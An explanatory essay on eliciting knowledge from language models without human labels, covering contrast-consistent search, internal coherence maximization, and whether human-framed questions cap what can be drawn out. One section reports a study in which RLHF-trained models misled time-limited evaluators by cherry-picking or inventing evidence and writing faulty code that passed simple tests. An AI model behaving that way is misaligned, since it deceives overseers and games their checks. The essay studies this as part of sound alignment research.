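# Human concepts in the question as a limit on label-free elicitation from superhuman models

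## Eliciting what a model knows without labels

Label-free elicitation, also called unsupervised elicitation, is a family of methods for drawing out what a language model has learned without showing it any answers from people. The methods matter most for models that know more than their supervisors, because nobody can provide reliable answers to train them on. People still write the questions, using human concepts. It is an open question whether this limits what the methods can elicit from a model whose concepts differ from ours.

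### Knowing and saying

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network over trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and scientific writing, and adjust its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody labels the sentences as true or false, but keeping track of truth should still help the model predict. If the chemistry in a text has been correct so far, it will probably stay correct, and a model that represents this will predict the next line better.

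The same objective explains why a pretrained model may not output what it knows. Its output is a guess at how a text continues, and much human text is wrong. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tested this by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the question of interest, since a good predictor should continue the pattern. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy in its output. The paper also extracted answers from the model's hidden activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. Its method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in those numbers that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. The accuracy of these answers did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after). The misleading prefix had little effect on most of the other models, so the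 experiment shows that a gap between what a model knows and what it outputs can exist, but not that the gap is usually large.

Here, a model "knows" an answer if its parameters or activations contain the information in a form that a light intervention could use. Burns and colleagues had a condition of this kind in mind, namely that a small classifier trained on the activations and the correct answers would do well. Knowing in this sense does not imply belief or awareness.

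### Elicitation and teaching

Elicitation means getting a model to use or report knowledge it already has, whereas teaching adds something new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the two are hard to tell apart from outside. A model with a hidden ability and a model without it can get the same score before training, and training can raise the score in both cases.

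Their proposal is to count how much information the training data put into the model. Training runs through the examples in order. Before each update one records the model's loss on the next label, which equals the number of bits needed to send that label to somebody who holds an identical copy of the model. A label that the model already predicts well costs almost nothing. From each of these costs one subtracts the average cost of a fresh example under the finished model:

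EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th label when the model first encounters it, L is the finished model's average loss on held-out examples, and EDL stands for excess description length. Suppose the loss on a yes-or-no task starts at 1 bit per label and ends at 0.1. If it drops to its final level after ten examples, the EDL is about 9 bits. If it falls linearly over 10,000 examples, the EDL is about 4,500 bits. Nine bits cannot encode much chemistry, so a model that becomes good at chemistry questions with an EDL of 9 bits presumably already contained the knowledge. This inference can fail, because a single example can sometimes rule out many candidate rules at once.

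*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning a pretrained model on only 1,000 samples and reaching the reasoning performance of o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model. It attributes the reasoning to pretraining and says the 1,000 samples gave the model a format for it. It then makes a much stronger claim, that what pretraining provides limits every later stage of training.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give reasons to doubt the stronger conclusion. They define elicitation relative to a budget: it makes more likely those behaviours that a model could already produce with a practical amount of sampling and search. Much reinforcement learning (training by reward) is of this sort, because it penalises the model for moving far from its pretrained state. Under that penalty, the relative probability of two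 responses a and b after training is

log [q(a)/q(b)] = log [p(a)/p(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β

where p is the probability before training, q the probability after it, R the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer starts out a thousand times rarer than a common mistake. The first term on the right is then about −6.9, and with β at 0.1 a reward advantage of 0.7 is enough to make the correct answer the more likely one. The change looks dramatic in a test score, yet the model could produce the answer all along. Training on material from a stronger model, or on the results of a long search with tools, is another matter, because it can bring in behaviour that the original model would never have produced in practice. Li and Liu call that capability creation. I think this is the better way to draw the line, though it has an awkward consequence: the same answer can count as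 hidden knowledge for a laboratory that can afford 10,000 samples and as missing for a user who can afford ten.

Label-free methods, almost by definition, elicit knowledge rather than teach it. Because they supply no correct answers, they can teach the model very little, and any true information that comes out must have been in the model already, apart from whatever people put into the questions.

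### Why human labels fail above human level

The usual way to elicit knowledge relies on human labels. People write example answers for the model to imitate, or they rate its answers and training pushes it towards high ratings, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both methods work reasonably well as long as the labellers are right, but they fail in different ways once the model surpasses the labellers.

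A model trained to imitate human labels also learns the labelers' mistakes. Suppose radiologists overlook a certain kind of hairline fracture nine times in ten. The best prediction of their label on those images is "no fracture", so a model scores worse for reporting the fracture, even if its activations represent it. More labels of the same kind will not help, because the error is systematic, and a more capable model will only predict the error more accurately.

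Ratings fail differently, since they reward any answer the rater accepts, whether or not it is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect under fairly ordinary training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, it wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes. After RLHF, evaluators approved the model's answers about the passages more often, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points depending on the reward, and its programs by 14.3 points, while correctness barely changed. With the reward built specifically for the passage task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model cherry-picked or invented supporting evidence, and its faulty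 programs tended to pass the simple tests that evaluators write.

These were small models (7 billion parameters), and on the programming task an automatic stand-in for the evaluators supplied the training reward. More importantly, the models were not superhuman. People working without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the passage questions, so the evaluators' time limit only simulated a gap in ability. But the mechanism requires only a difference between what is correct and what looks correct to the rater. A model more capable than its raters widens that difference, and giving them more time would not close it.

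### Methods without labels, and what people still supply

A label-free method reads or trains a model without human-provided answers. Contrast-consistent search reads answers from the model's activations. Internal coherence maximization searches for a set of answers that the model can easily predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them.

Procedures that depend on human answers get worse once questions become too hard for people. Researchers hope that label-free procedures can avoid this limit, because they take in no human answers and can run the same way on easy questions as on ones no expert could answer. A procedure's record on questions people can check would then be some evidence about how it does on questions they can't. This assumes that a model represents the answers to hard questions in much the same way as the answers to easy ones, which nothing in the procedure guarantees.

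*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports one encouraging test. The task was to judge which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely the man's. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time. Internal coherence maximization reached about 80%, matching training on the true answers, whereas prompting the model with the annotators' labels left much of its ability unused.

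The researchers could score this result only because the bloggers had stated their own gender. The case is unusual because the question is too hard for people to judge from the text, yet the answer is known. In the intended uses of these methods, no such answers would be available. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) warn in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that an inadequate method could then keep failing unnoticed. When they tested a range of label-free methods on less convenient data, none was reliable. Leaving out human answers therefore removes one known cause of failure above human level, but does not establish that the methods work there.

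The question in the blog test, "Was the author a man?", relies on an ordinary human category, so the annotators could easily ask it even though they could not answer it reliably.

Even without labels, people still contribute the question. Wen and colleagues acknowledge in their summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, that their algorithm still needs human input such as a task description. When they trained a chat assistant without human labels, people chose the responses to compare and wrote the sentence for the model to judge: "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". They also imposed the rule that A and B cannot each be better than the other. Here, "task framing" means everything people supply besides answers: the question wording, the answer options, the choice of inputs and the consistency rules.

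### One illness in two ontologies

An ontology is the set of objects, properties and distinctions that a person or model uses to represent the world. A patient and a doctor can have different ontologies for the same illness. The patient thinks in terms of dizzy spells, good and bad weeks, and a tiredness that seems unrelated to the dizziness. The doctor thinks in terms of blood pressure, the balance organ of the inner ear and red-cell count. Some concepts translate easily between the two, but others do not. "Dizziness" covers several conditions that the doctor distinguishes, and the dizziness and tiredness may be one condition, anaemia. Suppose the patient asks "Is the dizziness getting better?" when there are two causes, one improving and one getting worse. The doctor knows more about the illness than the patient does, but she cannot honestly answer yes or no. In person she would explain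 why, but a method that offers only two answers doesn't allow that.

Suppose a model takes the doctor's place. It has learned from a very large body of tissue measurements and medical text, and it predicts better than any specialist which patients will respond to a drug. It relies on a distinction that no biologist has drawn, which groups some tissue that textbooks call inflamed with some that they call healthy. The patients who respond are those with tissue in this group. The model's users, who don't know about this distinction, apply a label-free method and ask yes-or-no questions in textbook terms, such as whether the tissue is inflamed, whether the drug acts on a given pathway, or whether the patient has subtype B of the disease.

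The case is invented, but milder versions exist. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, examined a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. According to Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the existing literature had linked the disease to methylation (chemical marks on the DNA), but the classifier relied mostly on the length of the fragments. A simple classifier that used only fragment length then scored an AUROC of 0.78 on an independent group, compared with 0.55 for one that used only methylation (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). That group had only 25 people, and the uncertainty range for the 0.78 score is wide, from 0.56 to 0.95. Biologists also already knew the concept of fragment length and used it in cancer research, but had not thought to apply it to Alzheimer's.

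Ophthalmologists apparently cannot tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina better than chance, according to evidence cited in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. Neural networks can, and *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports AUROC values of 0.93 and 0.97 from two large studies. A statistical model restricted to known clinical parameters, such as the angle of the blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, reached 0.779 in young adults. These results come from different groups of people, so they are only roughly comparable, but the networks seem to pick up something that the list of parameters leaves out. It could be a distinction nobody has named, or many familiar ones added together.

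In the invented case, the users can ask whether a given patient will respond, and may well get the right answer, but they have no words for the distinction behind it. Ontology identification is the work of finding which parts of a model's representation correspond to given human concepts, and here the users' concepts may have no neat counterpart in the model. The procedure uses no human answers, so the labellers' ignorance cannot limit it, but the vocabulary of the questions might.

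## Where human concepts enter a method that uses no labels

The wording of the questions is the most visible human contribution to a label-free method, but people contribute in other places too, as they do in both contrast-consistent search (CCS), from 2022, and internal coherence maximization (ICM), from 2025. The human choices are easy to see in CCS because it is the simpler of the two.

### Contrast-consistent search

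CCS starts from a list of questions, each with two possible answers, and turns each question into two texts that differ only in the answer at the end. For example, the question might be whether the sentiment of the film review "I loved this movie" is positive or negative, with one text ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". Burns and colleagues call this a contrast pair and write it x⁺ and x⁻. Exactly one of the two texts is true if the question has a definite answer and the options exclude each other. Whoever writes the question therefore supplies the concept (sentiment), the two answers, and the fact that one answer negates the other.

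The model reads both texts, and CCS records its activations at the last token, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). These differ for two reasons: the texts end in different words, and one text is true while the other is false. Only the difference in truth is of interest. To remove the effect of the words, CCS subtracts from each activation the average of its group:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average over all texts with the first answer and μ⁻ the average over all texts with the second. This normalisation takes out whatever the "Yes" texts have in common. It leaves the difference in truth intact only if the right answer is sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No". If it were always "Yes", being true and ending in "Yes" would coincide, and the subtraction should remove both.

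Next comes the probe, a small classifier that turns an activation into a probability of being true, p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b). Here θ is a direction in the space of activations, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. CCS looks for the θ and b that give the lowest average value of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would make this term zero, so the right-hand term adds a penalty unless at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0.25. With 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65, the highest of the three. Two low probabilities are the sensible output when neither answer is right, as with the patient's question about the dizziness, but training pushes the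 probe towards a definite answer anyway.

The probe sorts the texts into two groups, but the loss does not determine which group is the true one, because replacing every p by 1 − p leaves the loss of a perfectly consistent probe unchanged. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues took this one missing bit from the correct answers. They scored both ways of labeling the groups on each test set and reported the better score. This raises chance accuracy slightly, to an average of about 52% on a test set of 400 questions.

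An appendix to the paper describes how to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group where the probe puts this new statement is the false one. This step replaces a human answer with another human concept, conjunction, and works only if the model handles conjunctions properly.

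### What produced the gain

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including sentiment, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. Excluding T0, which had already trained on nine of the ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own zero-shot answers, given without any worked examples. On RoBERTa, CCS did about 2 points worse than zero-shot. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so CCS missed a good deal of what the activations contained.

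The 67.2% baseline was itself adjusted upward from a raw zero-shot accuracy of 62.8%. The researchers shifted each model's threshold so that half of its predictions fell on each side, which helped because they had balanced the datasets so that half of the correct answers did too. Knowing the mix of answers therefore added 4.4 points, slightly more than CCS added to the adjusted baseline.

Of what CCS added, the contrast pairs seem to matter far more than the loss. *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast* argues that once the pairs exist, standard unsupervised methods do about as well. The original results support this: when Burns and colleagues took the difference between the two activations in each pair and split these differences along the direction in which they varied most, accuracy was 70.1%, about a point lower than with CCS. Truth is easy to find here largely because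 somebody has prepared pairs of texts that differ in almost nothing else. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most salient difference left after normalisation need not be the desired knowledge, although CCS implicitly assumes that it is.

### Internal coherence maximization

ICM works with a model's output probabilities instead of its activations. Each example is a text containing a question and a claim about it, followed by "I think this Claim is" and then either "True" or "False". ICM looks for a set of labels that fit together, and it measures fit in two ways.

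One measure is mutual predictability. For each example, ICM puts all the other examples and their labels into the prompt and reads off how probable the model finds the label of the remaining one. It then adds up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σᵢ log P_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ, D without example i)

Here D is the labelled set, xᵢ an example, yᵢ its label, and P_θ the probability the pretrained model assigns. The sum is high when the labels look as if they all follow a single rule that the model recognises.

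The other measure is logical consistency. People write a function c that equals 1 when the labels on two examples clash and 0 when they do not. For mathematics, two solutions to the same problem with different final answers cannot both be true. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. Adding up c over all pairs of examples gives I(D), and the overall score is

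U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of predictability against consistency. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 if the search is too slow.

ICM can't try every possible labelling, so it searches for one that scores well. It starts with eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, repairs any inconsistencies this causes, and recomputes the score. If the score has risen, ICM keeps the change. If the score has fallen, ICM keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in score and T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls slowly. A change that lowers the score by 5 is kept about 61% of the time at the start and about 2% of the time by the thousandth step. Accepting some of these changes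 early on helps the search escape bad starting labels. The search can also return to an example and relabel it. In the tests it needed between two and four steps per example. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

### Four sums by hand

A small invented case shows how much of the work each part does. The four claims are

- a: 17 + 25 = 42
- b: 17 + 25 = 32
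- c: 38 + 14 = 52
- d: 38 + 14 = 42

and a person supplies the rule that exactly one claim about each sum is true. So a and b must have opposite labels, and so must c and d. Suppose the model gives each label the probability shown in the table when it sees the other three.

| Labels for a, b, c, d | Probability of each label | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
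| False, True, False, True | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |
| False, False, False, False | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

For the top row, P(D) is 4 × ln 0.90 = −0.42, and multiplying by 50 gives −21.1. The two uniform labellings each contain two clashes, but I(D) is 4 for each because the sum counts each pair in both orders.

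The correct labelling scores higher than its mirror image and the mixed labelling, but the uniform labellings score higher still, because a fourth "True" is very likely after three examples labelled "True", and a penalty of 4 is small beside a weight of 50. For the correct labelling to score highest here, α would have to be below about 18. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising U alone left many clashes, so ICM repairs clashes directly as well. It takes a clashing pair, tries the combinations that the rule permits, and adopts the best one if it improves the score. Enforcing the rule strictly leaves only four of the sixteen possible labellings, and the correct one scores highest among them.

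The exact form of the rule also matters. Wen and colleagues' rule for mathematics forbids two different answers from both being true, but does not require either to be true. Under this weaker rule, labeling all four claims false creates no contradiction and gets the best score, −10.3. The search starts from mixed labels, so it may not reach this labeling, but the score does not prevent it from doing so. Ruling it out requires knowing that somebody has included a right answer among the claims.

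The labelling in the top row and its mirror image divide the claims in the same way. The top row scores higher because the model was trained on a great deal of text in which people call correct sums true. ICM thus gets the bit that CCS lacks from the ordinary human meaning of the word "true".

### Benchmarks, and an assistant from one sentence

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta. On GSM8K, where the task is to judge whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct, fine-tuning on ICM's labels gave 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for fine-tuning on the benchmark's own answers, known as gold labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. Before fine-tuning, the models were close to guessing, at about 48% on GSM8K and 60% on TruthfulQA. CCS reached 67.0% and 63.0%, even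 though the researchers used its best layer and the better of its two readings.

On the third benchmark, Alpaca, the task is to judge which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. ICM's labels gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% from human labels. The human training labels came from one annotator per pair, but the correct answers in the test were the majority vote of four. ICM therefore predicted the majority view of four people better than a model trained on individual opinions did, which is useful, but the target was still a human judgement.

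A further experiment suggests that ICM's labels reflect something in the model. Wen and colleagues made sets of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had errors placed at random, and these gave clearly worse results. Presumably ICM's errors follow the model's own understanding of the task, so they disturb it less.

The largest test was the chat assistant. It used 5,000 pairs of replies and the single description "more helpful, harmless, and honest". Because one example can run to thousands of tokens, the researchers could not fit all the others into a prompt, so they fine-tuned the model instead. They divided the pairs into groups, fine-tuned the model on all groups but one, used the fine-tuned model to relabel the remaining group, and repeated this for each group. They then used the labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and trained the assistant by reinforcement learning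 against that reward model. A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored this assistant about as highly, on average, as one trained with human labels. The assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

The results for the reward models alone are more mixed. With Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained on 5,000 human-labelled pairs did better on average than one trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM, which in turn beat one trained on 512 human-labelled pairs by 6%. A description of a few words works this well only because pretraining text discusses helpfulness, harm and honesty at great length. When Wen and colleagues chose an arbitrary target that the description did not mention, a preference for poems about the sun, ICM did no better than chance.

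### What people supply, and what would break without it

The human contributions to the two methods are easiest to compare side by side.

| What people supply | In CCS | In ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording | 8 to 13 prompts for each dataset | A claim such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" |
| Binary answers | Two labels, such as "Yes" and "No" | "True" and "False" |
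| Negation | The contrast pair itself | Only through the consistency rules |
| Consistency rules | Two probabilities that add up to 1 | A function written for each kind of task |
| Choice of inputs | Up to 1,000 questions per dataset, with balanced answers | About 2,000 to 2,600 claims, linked by question or by pair |
| Gold labels | Scoring, and deciding which group means "true" | Scoring, and the consistency rule for TruthfulQA |

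The exact wording of a question matters less than one might expect. CCS varied about half as much across prompts as zero-shot output did, and a probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets. But a label-free method still needs a question. Without one, it could divide a collection of texts into two groups, but nobody would know what the groups meant or why this division was better than any other. Later stress tests by Canavan and colleagues showed that even a clear question doesn't guarantee the intended division.

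Having only two answers is mostly a convenience. ICM already picks the most probable label from whatever set people provide, and CCS would extend to more options with some changes to the loss. The assumption that one of the options is right is harder to drop. For two datasets in the CCS experiments, which sort texts into four or fourteen topics, Burns and colleagues built each question from the correct topic and a wrong one drawn at random, so the correct answer helped to decide which options the model saw. For a question beyond human knowledge, nobody could guarantee that the right answer was on the list. One could add "neither" as an option, but a method would also have to choose it when appropriate, and Canavan and colleagues found that label-free methods were about as confident on political value judgements as on mathematics.

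CCS needs negation. Without the pairs, its data would be ordinary texts that differ in topic, length and style, and any of these differences would probably outweigh truth. ICM does not need negation, because mutual predictability does not require the opposite of a claim. Negation seems the least specific to humans of everything in the table, since any system that represents claims as true or false has some use for it. But the predicate being negated is still a human concept. For example, "not inflamed" covers all the tissue that the textbook concept leaves out, however varied the model's representations of that tissue may be.

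How much ICM needs its consistency rules depends on the task. When Wen and colleagues removed them on Alpaca, the search almost always gave every claim the same label, while on TruthfulQA the results became only moderately worse. One might instead require half the labels to be "True", but this assumes that half the claims are true. So far the rules have been easy to write, because 42 and 32 are obviously different answers. Deciding whether "the drug acts on pathway A" excludes "the drug acts on pathway B" takes knowledge of biology, and a mistaken rule would force some labels to be wrong.

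Wen and colleagues write that their rule for TruthfulQA was that two different answers to a question cannot both be correct. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rule in use was stronger and relied on gold labels: answers with the same gold label had to receive the same label from ICM, and answers with opposite gold labels had to receive opposite ones. For example, one question is about the biggest city in Europe that does not host the national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg had to be labelled either all right or all wrong. If the model is sure about London, the rule determines the other three labels, so part of the 90.9% may come from leaked gold labels.

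People must also choose the inputs, and their choice can carry information about the answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that every training set in the original CCS experiments had balanced answers, which means the method might not be truly unsupervised, and shows that imbalance can make it fail. People can't deliberately balance a set when they don't know the answers. In a search for malicious code, for instance, nearly all the examples would be harmless. A method can run without balanced inputs, but the loss of accuracy is hard to predict. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS got worse when every claim in the training set was correct but stayed accurate when every claim was wrong. The inputs also determine which of the model's distinctions can show up at all. If all the patients in the invented drug case had tissue from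 the same side of the model's unnamed distinction, no labelling of those patients could reflect it.

Label-free methods can run without gold labels, but researchers have used gold labels for more than scoring. They have used them to decide which reading of a CCS probe means "true" and, as in the tests by Canavan and colleagues, to choose the layer from which to take the activations. The conjunction trick could replace the labels for the first purpose, and researchers could choose the layer by its unsupervised loss instead.

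Human labels are harder to replace when checking whether the method has worked. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. They confirmed with the original researchers that their settings were the same. Only someone with gold labels could have known to stop at the peak. Gold labels also limit what a benchmark can measure. If a model sorted replies by a better notion of helpfulness than the annotators had, every disagreement with them would count as an error.

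### Examples with random labels

A pretrained model given a single claim and no examples may not recognise the task. Some of ICM's gain could therefore come from making the task clear rather than from finding correct labels. To separate these two effects, Shrivastava and colleagues put examples with random labels in the prompt, half "True" and half "False". These examples show what the claims look like, which words can serve as answers, and that both answers occur, but not which claims are correct.

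The study measures how much of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with gold labels a method closes. Prompting with randomly labeled examples closed 53% to 93% of this gap, depending on the benchmark. Fine-tuning on labels produced from such prompts closed 62% to 96% of the corresponding gap. On Alpaca, one randomly labeled example brought the model to within a percentage point of prompting with correct labels. On GSM8K, four randomly labeled examples added about 10 points, but accuracy with random labels leveled off at about 61%, while accuracy with correct labels kept rising to about 68% with sixteen examples.

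Bootstrapping and enforcing the consistency rules between rounds closed most of the remaining gap. In bootstrapping, the model's predictions from one round become the labelled examples for the next. Two rounds were enough to close 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91% to 99% with fine-tuning. This simple procedure leaves out ICM's explicit search for mutually predictable labels, although bootstrapping probably increases mutual predictability indirectly. It also takes far less computing time. With the larger Llama model, ICM took hours on four high-end processors to label 256 examples, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

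On these benchmarks, conveying the task and its format can account for more than half of the available gain, and sometimes nearly all of it. The contributions overlap, so subtracting this share does not give the contribution of ICM's search. The percentages also depend on the zero-shot starting point, which was unusually low in some of the original experiments. The original prompts ended in a space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number, and removing the space improved the results. On the blog-author task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75%, compared with the roughly 65% that Wen and colleagues had reported, and the ceiling with gold labels was only about 78%. Random labels lowered accuracy on that task, but a single round of bootstrapping reached the ceiling.

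With about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000, fine-tuning on gold labels improved by about 10 points, while the label-free methods mostly stayed the same or fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the model learned something new from the additional gold labels.

The benchmark gains are therefore weak evidence about a model with concepts unlike ours. School mathematics, common misconceptions and helpful replies all appear in pretraining text under their human names, so a few examples are enough to indicate which one is meant. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple techniques to bring out superhuman knowledge from very powerful models. They mention the danger of a human belief that is wrong but consistent and salient to the model. Predictions based on such a belief could agree with one another and satisfy every consistency rule.

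## The argument for a ceiling and the limits it could mean

Even a label-free method that never made a mistake would depend on people for its questions, which arguably caps what it can get out of a model. The full argument does not seem to be in print, and the version here is reconstructed from claims that different authors make separately.

1. A label-free method answers only the questions people put to it.
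2. People state those questions in human concepts.
3. A much stronger model knows things that human concepts do not express.
4. The method has no other channel through which knowledge could come out.

If all four premises hold, the knowledge in premise 3 stays inside the model, however strong the model becomes.

### Who asserts which premise

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a mathematical account of ICM and related methods, describes them as using only unlabelled questions and a pretrained model, which is close to premise 1. Wen and colleagues come close to premise 2. They present ICM as a way to draw out specific concepts that a model learned in pretraining, and they call their examples (mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness) important human concepts. They also expect people to stay involved afterwards, writing the principles an assistant should follow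 and checking that the model interprets them as intended.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) openly defend premise 3 in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines conceptualise the world differently, and they picture human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets. They expect the gap in communication to widen as machines surpass people. Even where the sets seem to overlap, as with sentiment, they expect careful inspection to reveal differences between a person's concept and a model's. They assume these claims more than they show them, so premise 3 needs separate evidence.

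Premise 4 is the weakest of the four. It is true of current label-free methods such as CCS and ICM, but it might not be true of other methods. Hewitt and colleagues want to invent new words for machine concepts, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes using puzzles to pass concepts from the chess program AlphaZero to grandmasters without any shared language.

The conclusion follows from the premises if "express" means the same thing throughout. But human concepts can fail to express something in more than one way, and each way leads to a different limit.

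### Four limits

Under a coverage limit, knowledge stays out of reach because people cannot pose any question about it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised the best human players with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the program may have recognised a general pattern on the board that no person had thought of, and they write that the concept behind the move is still not understood. Spectators could ask whether the move was good, but not whether the same pattern was present on another board, because they did not know the pattern existed.

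A fit limit arises when people can pose the question but it has no definite answer in the model's terms, because the question's distinctions don't match the model's. Suppose somebody who has never heard of relativity asks a physicist whether two flashes of light far apart in space happened at the same time. If the flashes were close enough in time that no signal could have passed from one to the other, the answer depends on how the observer is moving, so even a physicist who knows everything about the flashes cannot answer yes or no.

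*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes the problem more exactly. It considers an idealised person who answers a question in two steps. The person uses observations to assign a probability to each possible state of the world, then applies a rule that turns those probabilities into an answer. The rule applies to the states in the person's own picture of the world. A model may receive the same observations but divide the world into different states, which makes it unclear how to apply the rule. The rule can produce answers richer than yes or no, such as "it probably just left" in reply to whether there is a cat in the room. Such answers would make some cases easier, but methods with two fixed labels cannot express them.

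Under a selection limit, the model has the intended concept, but the method selects a different one. The clearest example is ICM's failure to pick up a preference for poems about the sun. The model surely has a concept of the sun, and anyone writing the instruction could have named it, but the instruction was only to choose the better poem.

Finally, there is a practical limit when human terms could express the knowledge, but only in a description too long to use. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a description in ordinary language may exist for any concept, though perhaps a "long and cumbersome one". They compare this to having to describe a house every time one wants to mention one.

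Only the coverage limit makes premise 3 true as stated. Under the cost limit, the premise is false in principle, although the knowledge may remain unelicited in practice. The fit limit adds a problem the argument leaves out, since a question can have no answer even when the model knows a great deal about its subject. The selection limit contradicts premise 1, because the method answers a question nobody asked.

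### Why none of this caps accuracy

The argument's premises are about which questions people can ask, so they leave open whether a model can answer those questions better than people can.

In the blog-author task, for instance, the annotators' poor answers did not limit the model's accuracy. Accuracy on the same questions can also rise with a stronger model. On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than training on gold labels with the smaller Llama model and about as well with the larger one. If the argument for a ceiling is right, a still stronger model could answer every question on the list perfectly and know far more that none of them cover.

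The selection limit lowers accuracy, to the level of guessing for the sun poems. But a clearer instruction would presumably raise it again, so there is no reason to link the drop to human ability. Under the fit limit, the affected questions have no right answer, so accuracy is not a meaningful measure for them.

### Three bits and two concepts

A small calculation shows the coverage limit and how it can fail to matter. Suppose the world has eight equally likely states, given by three bits a, b and c. The model knows all three bits, but people have concepts only for a and b.

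A yes-or-no question divides the eight states into those where the answer is yes and those where it is no, which can be done in 2⁸ = 256 ways. If the answer can depend only on a and b, just 2⁴ = 16 of these questions remain. Asking all 16 reveals a and b, which are 2 of the 3 bits, and repeating any of them adds nothing. If a stronger model tracks 20 such bits, the same 16 questions still reveal only 2, so the share of the model's knowledge they elicit falls from two thirds to a tenth.

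Next, add an outcome Y that is 1 when a and c differ and 0 when they match (Y = a XOR c).

| a | b | Y if c = 0 | Y if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row contains one 0 and one 1, so a person who knows a and b can identify the row but has learned nothing about Y. Predicting Y from the 16 answers is no more accurate than guessing at random, even though the model can determine Y with certainty.

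But people may well be able to name Y and ask about it directly. The answer provides one bit and, together with a, determines c. For example, if a is 1 and Y is 0, then c must be 1. People then learn all three bits, although nobody has a word for c. They would learn less if Y were 1 only when a and c are both 1. The answer would then reveal c in the half of cases where a is 1 and nothing about c in the other half, for an average of 2.5 bits in total.

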